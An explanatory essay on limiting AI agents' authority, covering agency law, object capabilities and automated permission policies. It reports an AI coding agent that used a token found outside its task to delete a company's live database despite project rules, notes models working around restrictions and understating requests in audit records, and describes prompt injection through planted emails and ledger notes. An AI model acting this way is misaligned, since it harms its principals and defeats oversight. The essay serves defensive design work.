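An agent should therefore treat a bare "fine" as acceptance of the result only, unless the context shows that the principal meant more. If the agent reads her reply too narrowly, she has to answer one more question on the next trip, but if it reads her reply too broadly, it may keep exceeding her limits without asking.

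### When repeated acceptance becomes authority

Repeated acceptance can still create authority for later acts. According to a comment to section 2.02 of the Restatement, which DeMott quotes, if the principal knew that the agent had done similar things before and did not object, that is evidence of authority. If the agent goes €15–30 over budget on three trips, reports it each time and hears no objection, it may reasonably believe that she will accept €20 on the fourth. It then has implied authority, just as Bill Hogan had authority to hire his brother because the church had let him do so before.

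The earlier acts must be similar to the new one. Three small overspends on luggage don't authorise a €400 upgrade. Claude Code's permission checker made this kind of mistake when it treated earlier approvals as covering new actions. The principal must also have known about the earlier overspends. If the agent had reported only "All booked" after every trip, she wouldn't have known, and the agent would have no authority to overspend. She can also end the authority at any time by telling the agent that €4,000 is a firm limit.

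### Systems that learn from past approvals

Some permission systems try to draw such inferences automatically. This is difficult because one approval fits many possible rules. If the team head approves €140 for bags, the rule might be to buy bags on every trip, to exceed any budget by up to €20, or to buy whatever makes travel easier. All three rules fit the Lisbon purchase, but they would lead to different purchases on the next trip.

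A cautious system generalises very little. AgentScope's *Permission System*, part of a framework for building agents, suggests a rule when it asks for approval. If the user accepts the rule, later identical calls run without a prompt. Such a rule is unlikely to surprise her, but it saves few prompts when the price or airline changes each time.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built six permission assistants and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from AI could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every context. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule. Yan, summarising the results, reports that such a rule might suit one case but not a later one. Tests with simulated users can expose this problem but can't show how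 often real people would accept an overly broad rule.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 participants train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share in tasks such as booking travel or filing taxes. For each item, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once. The researchers then built a model to predict these decisions by combining a language model, which was given the participant's profile and earlier choices, with a method based on what similar people had chosen.

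The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. People had chosen to share in 69.3% of the test cases, so a program that always shared would have been right that often. The model scored only 66.9% without any past decisions, and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier tasks.

The model's errors matter more than its average accuracy. It would have shared 15.2% of the items that people had said never to share. When the researchers accepted only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would have to decide the rest.

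The model's accuracy also varied by type of data. It was 95.4% for accommodation details, 75.9% for travel itineraries and 59.1% for payment details. Most of its errors with payment details were wrongful refusals. It refused 87.5% of the payment-detail requests that people would have allowed, so a Lisbon agent using this model would often be unable to pay.

Past choices in one area can also lead the model to make wrong predictions in another. One participant readily shared data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but usually refused to share it for social, financial and shopping tasks. The model predicted that person's decisions correctly only 49% of the time.

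A more basic limit is that Wu and colleagues scored the model only on "always" and "never" answers, in which people had explicitly decided for the future. For data that the tasks needed, about 55% of answers applied only once. The results therefore show that software can often extend a preference the user meant to be general, but not that it can recognize when the user meant a yes to apply only once.

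Past approvals may also be poor evidence of what people want. When participants wrongly believed a task needed an item of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that learns from such answers also learns the mistake behind them. In legal terms, it treats approvals as authority without checking whether the principal knew the material facts.

### Undoing instead of limits

If a principal can easily reverse an act, she may not need to limit it beforehand. She can review the agent's work and undo whatever she dislikes. Nobody can list every unwanted act in advance, but people often recognise one when they see it. Limits and prompts also slow down the acts the principal wants, which are usually the majority. The argument is strong for some tasks. For example, a programmer whose files have a full version history loses little by letting an agent edit them freely.

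The rule for when to ask, from the previous section, supports this. Asking is worthwhile only when d × p × L is greater than c, and the loss L is smaller if she can undo the act. Let n be the chance that she notices the problem in time, and u the cost of undoing it. Then L becomes

n × u + (1 − n) × L

Suppose the €1,800 hotel allows free cancellation until Friday, and cancelling takes €5 of the team head's time. As before, there is a 10% chance that she would object (p), an 80% chance that she notices a problem when asked (d), and a €5 cost of asking (c). If she is 99% sure to notice a bad booking by Friday, the expected loss from one is €22.95. Asking first would save only €1.84 on average, less than the €5 it costs, so the agent should book. If she is 90% sure to notice, the expected loss is €184.50 and asking saves €14.76 on average, so the agent should ask. The two options break even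 when she is about 97% sure to notice.

The argument fails for acts that nobody can reverse. If the agent sends passport scans to the wrong address, it can't undo the disclosure. Other acts are only partly reversible. The agent can move a meeting back to its old time, but the people attending may have changed their plans. Cancelling a flight may bring a refund, but the cheap fare may be gone. Undoing an act can also require separate authority, since cancelling a booking is another act on the principal's behalf.

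Undoing also depends on what the principal finds out. A report of "All booked" lowers n, perhaps far below 97%, even if every booking is refundable. A detailed log helps only if its contents are true. *Janus* (2026), which is unrelated to the work by Brigham and colleagues, describes a system that requires an agent to make a signed record before an action takes effect. In a lending test with a simulated reviewer who approved everything, the system's fixed check refused all 41 loans that the model had declared as over its limit. But it paid seven others because the model had understated the request in the record, and the signature proved only what the model had written.

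Finally, judging acts only afterwards rewards an agent for acting without asking. People often put up with a finished booking they would have refused if asked beforehand, because undoing it takes effort. The law gives a human agent some reason not to exploit this. An agent who obtains ratification by misrepresentation doesn't benefit from it, and the agent stays liable if the principal ratifies only to avoid a loss. An AI agent has no such liability, and if its developer trains it on whether users accept the results, it may learn that anything people don't bother to reverse is permitted. A system that turns acceptances into permissions would make this worse, because each small overspend a user accepts could become evidence that a larger one is allowed.

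A principal can therefore rely on undoing an act, instead of limiting it in advance, when reversing it takes little money or effort, it affects nobody else and the principal will almost certainly notice a problem in time. The cancellable hotel may meet these conditions, but the non-refundable fares, the passport data and the meeting do not.

### What the agent should report

The Restatement's disclosure rule for conflicts of interest covers any fact that the agent knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. This is a good standard for an AI agent's report too, because the principal can't properly approve or undo what she doesn't know about. Salerno and colleagues found that users want to be able to work out afterwards what an agent did.

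For the Lisbon trip, a useful report might read: "I booked the trip for €4,020, which is €20 over your limit. The flights were €2,080, the hotel €1,800 and four checked bags €140. You didn't mention bags, so I assumed you wanted them. You can cancel the bags for free until Thursday, but the flights are non-refundable. I gave the hotel all four names and passport numbers, but no scans. The outbound flight clashes with your Tuesday meeting, which I haven't moved."

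The report gives the total, not just whether the trip is within budget, because the agent may not realise that it has exceeded its authority. If it took the limit to cover only the flights and hotel, it could honestly report that the trip was under budget, and the team head could not spot the misunderstanding.

The overspend comes first because she may not read to the end. A list of every web page the agent visited would be more complete, but would make the €20 easier to miss.

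The agent should also record exactly which version of the facts the team head approved. The second *Janus* reports that, in testing, its system could attach an approval to an attempted action rather than to the specific proposal the reviewer had seen. If the team head says "fine" to €140 for bags and the airline then cancels the order and offers them again at €200, the agent needs to ask her again.

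## Object capabilities: limiting what the agent is able to do

Limits stated in words work only if the agent notices them, interprets them correctly and follows them. For some actions, the principal can avoid relying on this by not giving the agent the means to act. An agent that can read the team head's calendar but can't edit it can't change her meeting there, however it interprets her instructions. Computer scientists developed such limits long before AI agents existed, because ordinary programs already had far more power than their tasks required.

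### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The standard example is a story from about 1977, told in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Hardy worked with systems at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. It concerns a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run.

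1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX.
2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler record them in a file in SYSX. To make this possible, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.
3. Users could also have the compiler save debugging information, and they chose the file by typing its name.
4. SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and typed it as the destination for the debugging information.
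5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, found that it did, and opened the file. The debugging information replaced the billing records.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler should have used the user's permissions for the debugging file and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permissions to use for each. He calls such a program a *confused deputy*.

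The first repairs considered didn't work well. Making the compiler reject every file in SYSX would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Checking for the name BILL would have protected only one sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats", choosing one source of authority for each request. That would have saved the billing records, but some programs needed more than two hats, and the system also had permissions that didn't involve files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

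The compiler's permission to write in SYSX is an example of *ambient authority*, which a program has because of what it is or whose account it runs under, whatever it is doing. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, credits the term to the computer scientists Mark Miller and Dean Tribble. Most desktop software still works this way. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, give the example of Solitaire, which needs only a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game. But it runs with all of the player's permissions, so it could search her email and sell what it finds.

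An AI agent that runs under its user's account has the same excess power, and text it reads can change what it does. Semgrep points out that an agent connected to files, a database, email and a command line can use all four at every step. An instruction planted in an email can therefore lead it to run a command, even if the user only asked for a summary of her mail.

### What a capability is, and how a program gets one

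A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. The original model appeared in Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 paper, *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. Under this model, Hardy's compiler would have received a capability for the statistics file from the staff and one for the debugging file from the user. The user couldn't have supplied a capability for BILL without having one.

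In an example from Miller and Shapiro, two Unix commands both copy a file, but the programs they run need different amounts of access. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program `cp` two file names, so `cp` needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files first and hands them to the program `cat`, which needs access to nothing else. Ordinary systems still give `cat` the rest of the user's permissions, while a capability system would give it only the two open files.

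Linux and Android also use the word "capabilities" for a feature that divides up an administrator's powers, but Duffy (2015), in *Objects as Secure Capabilities*, warns that this feature is closer to ordinary access control.

In an *object-capability* system, a program consists of objects, small bundles of code and data that can affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, lists four ways in which an object can come to hold a reference to another:

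- Initial conditions: it already held the reference when the system started.
- Parenthood: it created the other object.
- Endowment: its creator held the reference and built it with a copy.
- Introduction: a third object that holds references to both sends it one.

Knowing or guessing an object's name isn't enough to get access to it, and an object can't pass on a reference it doesn't have. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity." If the team head's software creates the Lisbon agent with a reference to her calendar but not to the passport folder, the agent can reach the folder only if something with access to it cooperates.

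These rules make it practical to apply the *principle of least authority*, under which each program should have only the access that its legitimate work requires. Miller distinguishes this *authority*, the power to cause an effect directly or through others, from *permission*, the right to use an object directly. Authority in this sense doesn't depend on what the principal wants, unlike authority in agency law.

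Suppose the Lisbon agent has permission to read the calendar but not to edit it, and can send email from the team head's account. If her assistant moves meetings whenever a request comes from that account, the agent still has the authority, in Miller's sense, to get the meeting moved. A list of who may edit the calendar would not show this authority.

### Standard ways to give less

A capability on its own gives full and permanent use of an object. A programmer who wants to give less puts a small object in between and hands out a reference to that instead.

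A *facet* offers only some of an object's operations, such as reading a file but not writing to it. A *revocable forwarder* passes every message on until its owner switches it off. In Miller's version, adapted from a 1974 design by David Redell, Alice makes a forwarder and a switch, gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch. An expiring reference is a forwarder that checks the time before passing a message on, and a single-use reference is a forwarder that switches itself off after the first. A *purse* holds a budget and subtracts each payment from it.

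In a capability system, Alice can give Bob revocable access to a resource by giving him a forwarder to it instead of direct access. If she turns the forwarder off, Bob still has permission to use it, but he no longer has any authority over the resource. Miller argues that researchers who claimed capability systems can't revoke access considered only permissions.

A forwarder can still leak if the object behind it replies with a direct reference to itself, because Bob can then bypass the forwarder. A *membrane* prevents this by wrapping every reference that passes through it in either direction. A membrane can't take back plain data that Bob has already read.

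### The Lisbon grant in code

The team head's grant needs a card capped at €4,000, a calendar that the agent can read but not change, and a way to give passport details to one hotel. In simplified pseudocode:

```
make_purse(card, limit):
    left = limit
    return an object with one operation:
        pay(seller, amount):
            if amount <= 0 or amount > left: refuse
            left = left - amount
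            card.charge(seller, amount)

make_calendar_reader(calendar):
    return an object with one operation:
        events(day): return calendar.events(day) as plain text

make_passport_sender(passports, hotel):
    used = false
    return an object with one operation:
        send():
            if used: refuse
            used = true
            hotel.submit(passports.names_and_numbers)

until(deadline, target):
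    return an object that passes each request to target
        before the deadline and refuses it afterwards

At the start, give the agent:
    until(Friday 18:00, make_purse(company_card, 4000))
    make_calendar_reader(my_calendar)

Once I have approved a hotel, give the agent:
    until(Friday 18:00,
          make_passport_sender(team_passports, approved_hotel))
```

The agent gets the purse but not the card, and it can't reach the variable `left` to raise its own budget. After it pays for the flights and the hotel, €120 remains, so an order for three bags succeeds but an order for four fails. The purse applies the €4,000 limit to the whole trip, whichever way the agent reads "it". It rejects amounts of zero or less because a negative payment would increase the budget.

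The calendar reader returns plain text because forwarders can leak authority. If it returned the calendar's own event objects, each might come with a "move" operation.

The passport sender combines a facet with a single-use reference. The agent can trigger the transfer but never sees the passport data, so it can't paste a passport number into an email or send the full scans. Trusted code must fill in `approved_hotel` from the booking that the team head approved, because if the agent could supply the address, it could send the data anywhere. The team head can't create this capability when she first gives the instruction, because nobody has chosen a hotel yet.

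The purse limits only the money spent through it. If the hotel charges another card at the desk, that payment doesn't come out of the purse, and the trip can cost more than €4,000.

This design doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will do. Miller explains why by comparing three sets:

- EA contains every effect that the agent could eventually bring about. Nobody can calculate this in general, because it depends on how every program involved will behave.
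- TA contains every effect that would be possible if each program did everything its references allow. One can calculate it by tracing which objects can reach which others.
- BA is a narrower estimate that also takes into account the known behaviour of some of the programs.

These sets satisfy

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

so an effect outside BA can't happen. TA is too pessimistic to be of much use here. It includes the agent draining the company card, since the agent can reach the purse and the purse can reach the card. BA excludes this because anyone who reads the purse's few lines can see that it never pays out more than its limit. The designer can assume that the model might attempt anything, and rely only on the purse. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, have since proposed formal definitions of these sets.

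The guarantee covers only effects produced through references. It doesn't cover covert channels, in which one program signals to another through, for example, the timing of its actions. It also fails if the purse's code or the underlying system has a flaw.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, the car-rental software company mentioned earlier. Jer Crane, the company's founder, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it found that two credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

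The agent needed a credential to delete the volume. It searched for one and found an API token, a string of characters that gives software access to a service, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single command that took nine seconds and also removed the backups Railway kept with it. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Railway had recovered the data by Sunday, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

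Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him of this when he made one. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest of several levels, and that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice between levels obvious. Both agree that this token could do far more than manage domains.

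If the token had been a facet that allowed only adding and removing domains, the agent could have found it and still been unable to delete the volume. Railway's narrower tokens might not have been enough, because Abdelwahab describes them as limited to a workspace, project or environment and doesn't mention limits on operations. A token for the staging environment would have protected the live database. But if Crane needed to manage domains on the live site, a token for the live environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the volume.

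The other patterns would have been less dependable. An expiring token would have helped only if it had already expired, and nobody could have revoked a token in nine seconds.

The token was also a piece of text, and any program that could read the file could use the token. In Miller's model, only knowledge limits access to data, so a program can get a secret from a readable file without following the rules for obtaining a capability. An agent that could access only the staging files would not have found the token.

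Crane's project rules, like Cursor's own, prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked. He concluded that such prompts are only advisory and that the systems the agent uses have to enforce the limits.

Railway's main fix was to make deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). That helps with mistaken deletions, but an agent with such a token could still copy customer records to an outside server.

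### What capabilities can't express

A capability limits which operations an agent can perform on which objects, but not the agent's purpose in performing them. The Lisbon purse rejects a €140 payment when only €120 is left, but it would pay €3,000 for flights to Madrid if it held enough money.

Semgrep's proposal for AI agents doesn't support its claim that capabilities can express "do this, but only for this purpose". An agent asks a server for a token and gives a purpose, such as summarising quarterly reports. The purpose goes into the audit trail and helps a person decide whether to approve the request. When the agent later uses the token, the server checks the file, the operation and the expiry time, so an agent with permission to read the reports for a summary can also read them for any other reason.

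Designers can turn part of a purpose into conditions. For example, a purse could pay only for flights to Lisbon in the week of the conference. That would block the trip to Madrid, but also a sensible flight to Porto if Lisbon's airport closed. The agent could still book a bad itinerary to Lisbon. A stronger argument for capabilities is that they limit the damage from a misunderstanding even when they can't prevent it. However badly the agent misjudges the purpose of the trip, it can't spend more than the €4,000 in the purse.

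Many useful tools grant broad access. A coding agent needs a command line because nobody can list every command in advance, and the Lisbon agent may have to search the team head's mail for news of a postponement without knowing which message contains it. Like `cp`, such an agent needs wide access to do the task as posed.

Defenders of capabilities would have trusted code do the broad part of the task and pass the agent a narrow result, as the command shell does for `cat`. Here the code could search the mailbox and give the agent only the messages from the conference organisers. Miller and Shapiro report that, in their experience of object-capability programming, large reductions in authority mostly happen naturally, but they were describing programs written in that style from the start. With today's agents, somebody has to build a narrow tool for each kind of work, which is easier to justify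 for a nightly report than for a single trip.

Two capabilities that are each harmless alone can do harm together. The Lisbon agent may need to read the team head's mail and write to hotels. A message planted in her inbox could then lead it to include confidential mail in a note to a hotel. An agent with only one of these capabilities couldn't leak her mail this way, because it would have either no way to send the mail or no access to it.

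One answer is to take capabilities away during the task, as the "Trust Ratchet" does in Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published on Cloudflare's blog. An operator decides beforehand which kinds of data are sensitive and which capabilities the agent should lose once it reads them. When the agent requests such data, the harness withholds it until every part of the system has applied the new limits. The agent can't regain the lost capabilities during that task.

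Silverlock illustrates this with a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with the company's ledgers. The agent can initially open support cases with outside vendors, but the harness removes that ability before the model receives the report. The agent then reads a note planted in a ledger and tries to follow its instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The attempt fails, even though the original grant allowed support cases. The agent can still post its summary to the finance team through a tool that accepts only a status and numerical totals, with no free-text field.

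Silverlock acknowledges that, under this design, a coarse policy will block harmless acts along with harmful ones, and data can still leak through a destination that remains open. If the Lisbon agent lost the power to write to hotels as soon as it read private mail, it couldn't answer the hotel's question about arrival times. A form with one field for the time would solve this problem, but it would be another narrow tool to build.

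Another approach is to split the work between components that share no capabilities. Miller and Shapiro show how to connect two untrusted programs by a one-way channel that carries only whole numbers. Neither program can use it to pass the other a capability, and the receiver can't send anything back. A component that reads the team head's mail could similarly tell the booking agent only the dates of the conference. Restricting the channel this way limits what can leak, but also what the booking agent learns about the trip.

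Finally, a grant can be too narrow for the agent to finish its task. Suppose the airline cancels the €2,080 flights and refunds the card. The purse in the pseudocode has no operation for refunds, so it still has only €120 left, and the agent can't buy replacements even though the trip would cost less than €4,000. The programmer didn't foresee refunds, just as the author of a scope statement may not foresee every circumstance.

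For large numbers of similar tasks, Silverlock would use records of past runs to find such gaps. If the system repeatedly denies a request and the work then fails, it proposes that the person responsible widen the grant. It also proposes removing permissions that many successful runs never used. The system never widens a grant by itself or in the middle of a task, since an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine. The agent may also need an unused permission in a rare emergency. This method doesn't help with one-time tasks, such as booking a single trip.

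A narrow grant can lead to overreach. The PocketOS agent started looking for a token after a credential problem interrupted its work, and Anthropic has described its own models working around restrictions when they couldn't complete a task as given. Withholding a capability protects the principal only if the agent can't find a substitute, such as a password in an old email. The agent also needs a legitimate way to ask for what it lacks.

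### Capability systems for AI agents

Endo, an open-source framework for the programming language JavaScript, provides such a way to ask. According to its documentation, Endo runs programs in compartments where holding a reference to an object means being able to use it. A program can obtain a capability only if something passes it in, returns it or places it in the program's surroundings. A programming language can't protect references between computers, so Endo relies there on encrypted connections and random numbers too large to guess. The blockchain company Agoric and the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask use parts of Endo to confine third-party code.

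Endo also includes a program called the Pet Dæmon, which lets users name capabilities and send them to one another. A guest program can send the user a request, which the user answers through a separate facet that the guest can't reach (Endo). *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, by the Endo developer kriskowal, describes a planned AI agent that would work this way. The agent would have to request even the credential for the language model it runs on. When the model wrote code, the agent would send the user a request to run it, so the user would see the code before it ran.

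In this design, ignoring a request has the same effect as refusing it, whereas under ambient authority an agent can act without asking. Frequent requests could still cause approval fatigue, so Endo's approach works best if the user gives the agent most of what it needs at the start and it seldom has to ask for more.

Other projects use expiring tokens rather than object references. *ElastOS*, another system for running programs, requires AI agents to hold a valid token with a limited scope for every action, according to Elastos' *AI and Agents*. Railway offers a connection for AI agents that uses short-lived tokens, doesn't store them on disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" because the connection has a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse any tool in the set that deletes or publishes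 something.

Silverlock's design would also tie each token to a cryptographic key that the harness holds and the model never receives. An agent that found a token in a file then couldn't use it without the key. This would have blocked the command the PocketOS agent sent, provided the agent couldn't also get the key.

Most agents still run on operating systems that give programs ambient authority. Hardy warned that some systems that added capabilities to ambient authority suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages. Semgrep's plan for moving to capability tokens shows how this can happen. In its second phase, servers accept the tokens but don't require them, and a request without one falls back on the agent's ordinary permissions. An agent whose token doesn't allow it to delete a file could still delete it by leaving the token out. The protection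 starts only in the third phase, when servers reject requests without a valid token, and even then Semgrep would keep an exception for older services.

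## Translating a task into enforceable permissions

A capability system can enforce a grant, but someone first has to decide what the grant contains. A programmer would need longer to write the purse, the calendar reader and the passport sender for the Lisbon trip than to book the trip. Having software work out the permissions from the team head's request would be less work, but the software would have to understand the request.

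### Granting access by choosing an object

A user's choice of an object can sometimes also serve as permission to use it. Someone who attaches a photo to an email has to pick the photo anyway, and the computer can treat that choice as permission for the mail program to read that one file. Ka-Ping Yee, a usable-security researcher, called this *security by designation* and contrasted it with security by admonition, in which software interrupts people with warnings. One of the design rules Yee published in 2002 says that a program should get a user's authority only through an action that the user understands as granting it.

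A *powerbox* applies this idea to files:

1. The program starts with no access to the user's files.
2. When the user clicks "Open", the program asks the powerbox, a trusted part of the system, to show a file picker. The program can't see the picker or click on it.
3. The user picks a file.
4. The powerbox gives the program access to that file and no other.

Apple's macOS does this for programs that run in its sandbox. In 2012 Roesner and colleagues extended the idea with *access control gadgets*, which are system-controlled buttons and drop areas that appear inside other programs. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that dragging a file onto an upload gadget authorises only that upload.

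A click matches intent well because the user can see the object and chooses one operation on it at one moment. An instruction like "Handle my travel" does not specify the object, the operation or the time. The agent has to find the flights and the hotel itself, the work may last for days, and some steps only become apparent along the way.

Designation can still cover parts of such a task. The team head could pick the four travellers from her contacts when she gives the instruction. Once the agent has found a hotel, her click on "Book this room for €1,800" could authorise that payment. For the work between those two steps, the agent needs permissions that nobody has designated.

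### Matching a request to existing permissions

Administrators usually write access policies for ordinary software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an AI agent often has no administrator, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. Several systems therefore use a language model to derive the policy from the request.

The simplest approach is to select from existing permissions. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the password. OAuth divides access into named permissions called scopes, such as "read calendar". *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025) adds a check before the agent receives any scopes. A trusted program captures the user's request and forwards it to the authorization server, which issues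 access tokens. When the agent asks for a tool, a language model on the server compares the user's request with the tool's name and description. The server issues a token only for the tools that the model classifies as suitable.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4o, now an old model, on synthetic tasks built from the tools of 12 public servers:

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools that the model allowed | Allowed tools that the task needed |
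|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | 81% |

Wrongly withholding even one needed tool can stop a whole task. If the model allows each needed tool 57% of the time and its decisions are independent, it will withhold at least one in about 81% of three-tool tasks; the measured figure was 78%. A newer model would probably do better, but the results also depended on how the task was worded. On a public set of three-tool tasks, the model allowed 86% of the needed tools. El Helou and colleagues attribute this to requests that mostly listed the actions one by one, which a request like "Handle my travel" does not do.

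MiniScope, a 2026 system by Zhu and colleagues, treats the choice of OAuth scopes as an optimisation problem. It records which scopes contain which others, then solves an integer program, a calculation that includes or excludes each scope to minimise a total weight. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Often several scopes will do. Google's catalogue of 517 interfaces lists alternative scopes for its operations, and the developer chooses among them. For example, an agent might be able to look up a meeting with permission either to read all of the team head's calendars or to read and edit a single calendar. Neither permission contains the other, so "the least access the task needs" doesn't determine which one to grant. In MiniScope, the choice depends on weights that someone has to set.

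### Writing rules for each task

A more basic limit of existing permissions, as Sharma and colleagues point out, is that an OAuth scope can permit transfers but can't specify a transfer of $100 to Bob. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write rules about the details of each tool call, such as "allow a Slack message only if the recipient is alice". Ordinary code between the agent and its tools then checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows.

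The agent often learns what it needs only as it works, so Progent lets the model propose changes to the policy. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a *narrowing* if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an *expansion* if it allows even one call that P did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, determines which one it is. Progent applies narrowings automatically and requires approval for expansions. For the Lisbon trip, restricting payments to the chosen hotel would be a narrowing. If a planted message persuaded the model to allow emails to a new address, that would be an expansion, and it would need approval however convincing the message was.

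On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can hijack agents doing banking, travel and office tasks, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful as before. The researchers had the system approve every expansion in these tests, to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates reflect how well the model wrote the policies. Without updates, the first policy reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

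*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text could lead Progent's model to loosen the policy, and that the guarantees depend on a correct and complete policy. The solver addresses only the first objection.

Progent's rules also check one call at a time, so they can't keep a running total. To enforce the €4,000 limit, the model would have to lower the maximum for the hotel to €1,920 after the agent spent €2,080 on flights. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* includes limiting the combined effect of several calls among the main unsolved problems. A system called Bounded Agents tracks budgets and past actions for this purpose, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026).

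Other designs also keep untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. Conseca, a 2025 prototype by Tsai and Bagdasarian, generated a policy for each task from trusted context only, in a form that people could check. CapScope, a newer system for coding agents, uses a separate language model call to predict which files and commands the job needs, based only on the user's request and the list of files (*Authority Is Not a String*, 2026). This separation protects the policy from planted instructions, but the model must write the policy before reading anything that might clarify the request.

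### Letting each website check the task

Sharma and colleagues built PAuth, a system in which websites enforce the policy and don't trust the agent at all. The main example is a user who writes, in effect, "If my Citi card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
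3. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines the call the bank should receive, which Sharma and colleagues call a *slice*. Chase's slice is a payment to Citi of one quarter of the balance, on condition that the balance is over $1,000.
4. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed record that shows where the number came from.
5. Chase checks the signature, calculates $300 and accepts that payment. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

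In the researchers' tests, PAuth allowed all 100 ordinary tasks without further approval and blocked all 634 calls that changed an amount, switched a tool or skipped a condition. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three tool calls, so approving each call by hand would have been tedious.

However, the tasks had to be precise. When a detail depends on a language model's judgement, PAuth represents it with a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the website asks the user. A site could calculate "the cheapest hotel on this list", but it would have to ask about "a hotel that would suit us". The agent can avoid the question by putting the chosen hotel into the task and asking the user to sign the new version, which is designation again, at the end of the search.

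PAuth would also reduce the team head's privacy. Each website has to read the task to check it, so the hotel would learn that she has €4,000 to spend.

### Sufficiency and tightness

A policy that blocks attacks doesn't necessarily fit the task. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests the fit directly with AuthBench, a set of 120 command-line tasks. (Sharma and colleagues' test set has the same name.) Before the work starts, a model reads the task, inspects the environment and writes a policy that specifies which files the agent may read, change or run. The researchers compared these policies with permission labels that people had reviewed. They also tested whether the task could succeed and whether an attack could.

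A policy is *sufficient* if it allows everything the task needs, and *tight* if it allows nothing more. If N is the set of permissions the task needs and G is the set that the policy grants, the policy is sufficient when N ⊆ G and tight when G ⊆ N. For policies that fall short, two fractions measure by how much:

sufficiency = |N ∩ G| / |N|

tightness = |N ∩ G| / |G|

Suppose that booking the Lisbon trip needs six permissions, and that a model might write either of these policies:

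| Permission | Needed | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail from the conference organisers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read all other mail | No | Yes | No |
| Read the calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the calendar | No | Yes | No |
| Search for flights and hotels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for the trip, up to €4,000 in total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay more than €4,000 | No | Yes | No |
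| Write to the hotel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Give the hotel names and passport numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send passport scans to anyone | No | Yes | No |

The broad policy grants all six needed permissions and four others, so its sufficiency is 100% (6/6) and its tightness is 60% (6/10). The narrow policy grants only four of the needed permissions and no others, so its sufficiency is 67% (4/6) and its tightness is 100% (4/4). With the narrow policy, the agent can pay for the room but can't answer the hotel's questions or complete the registration.

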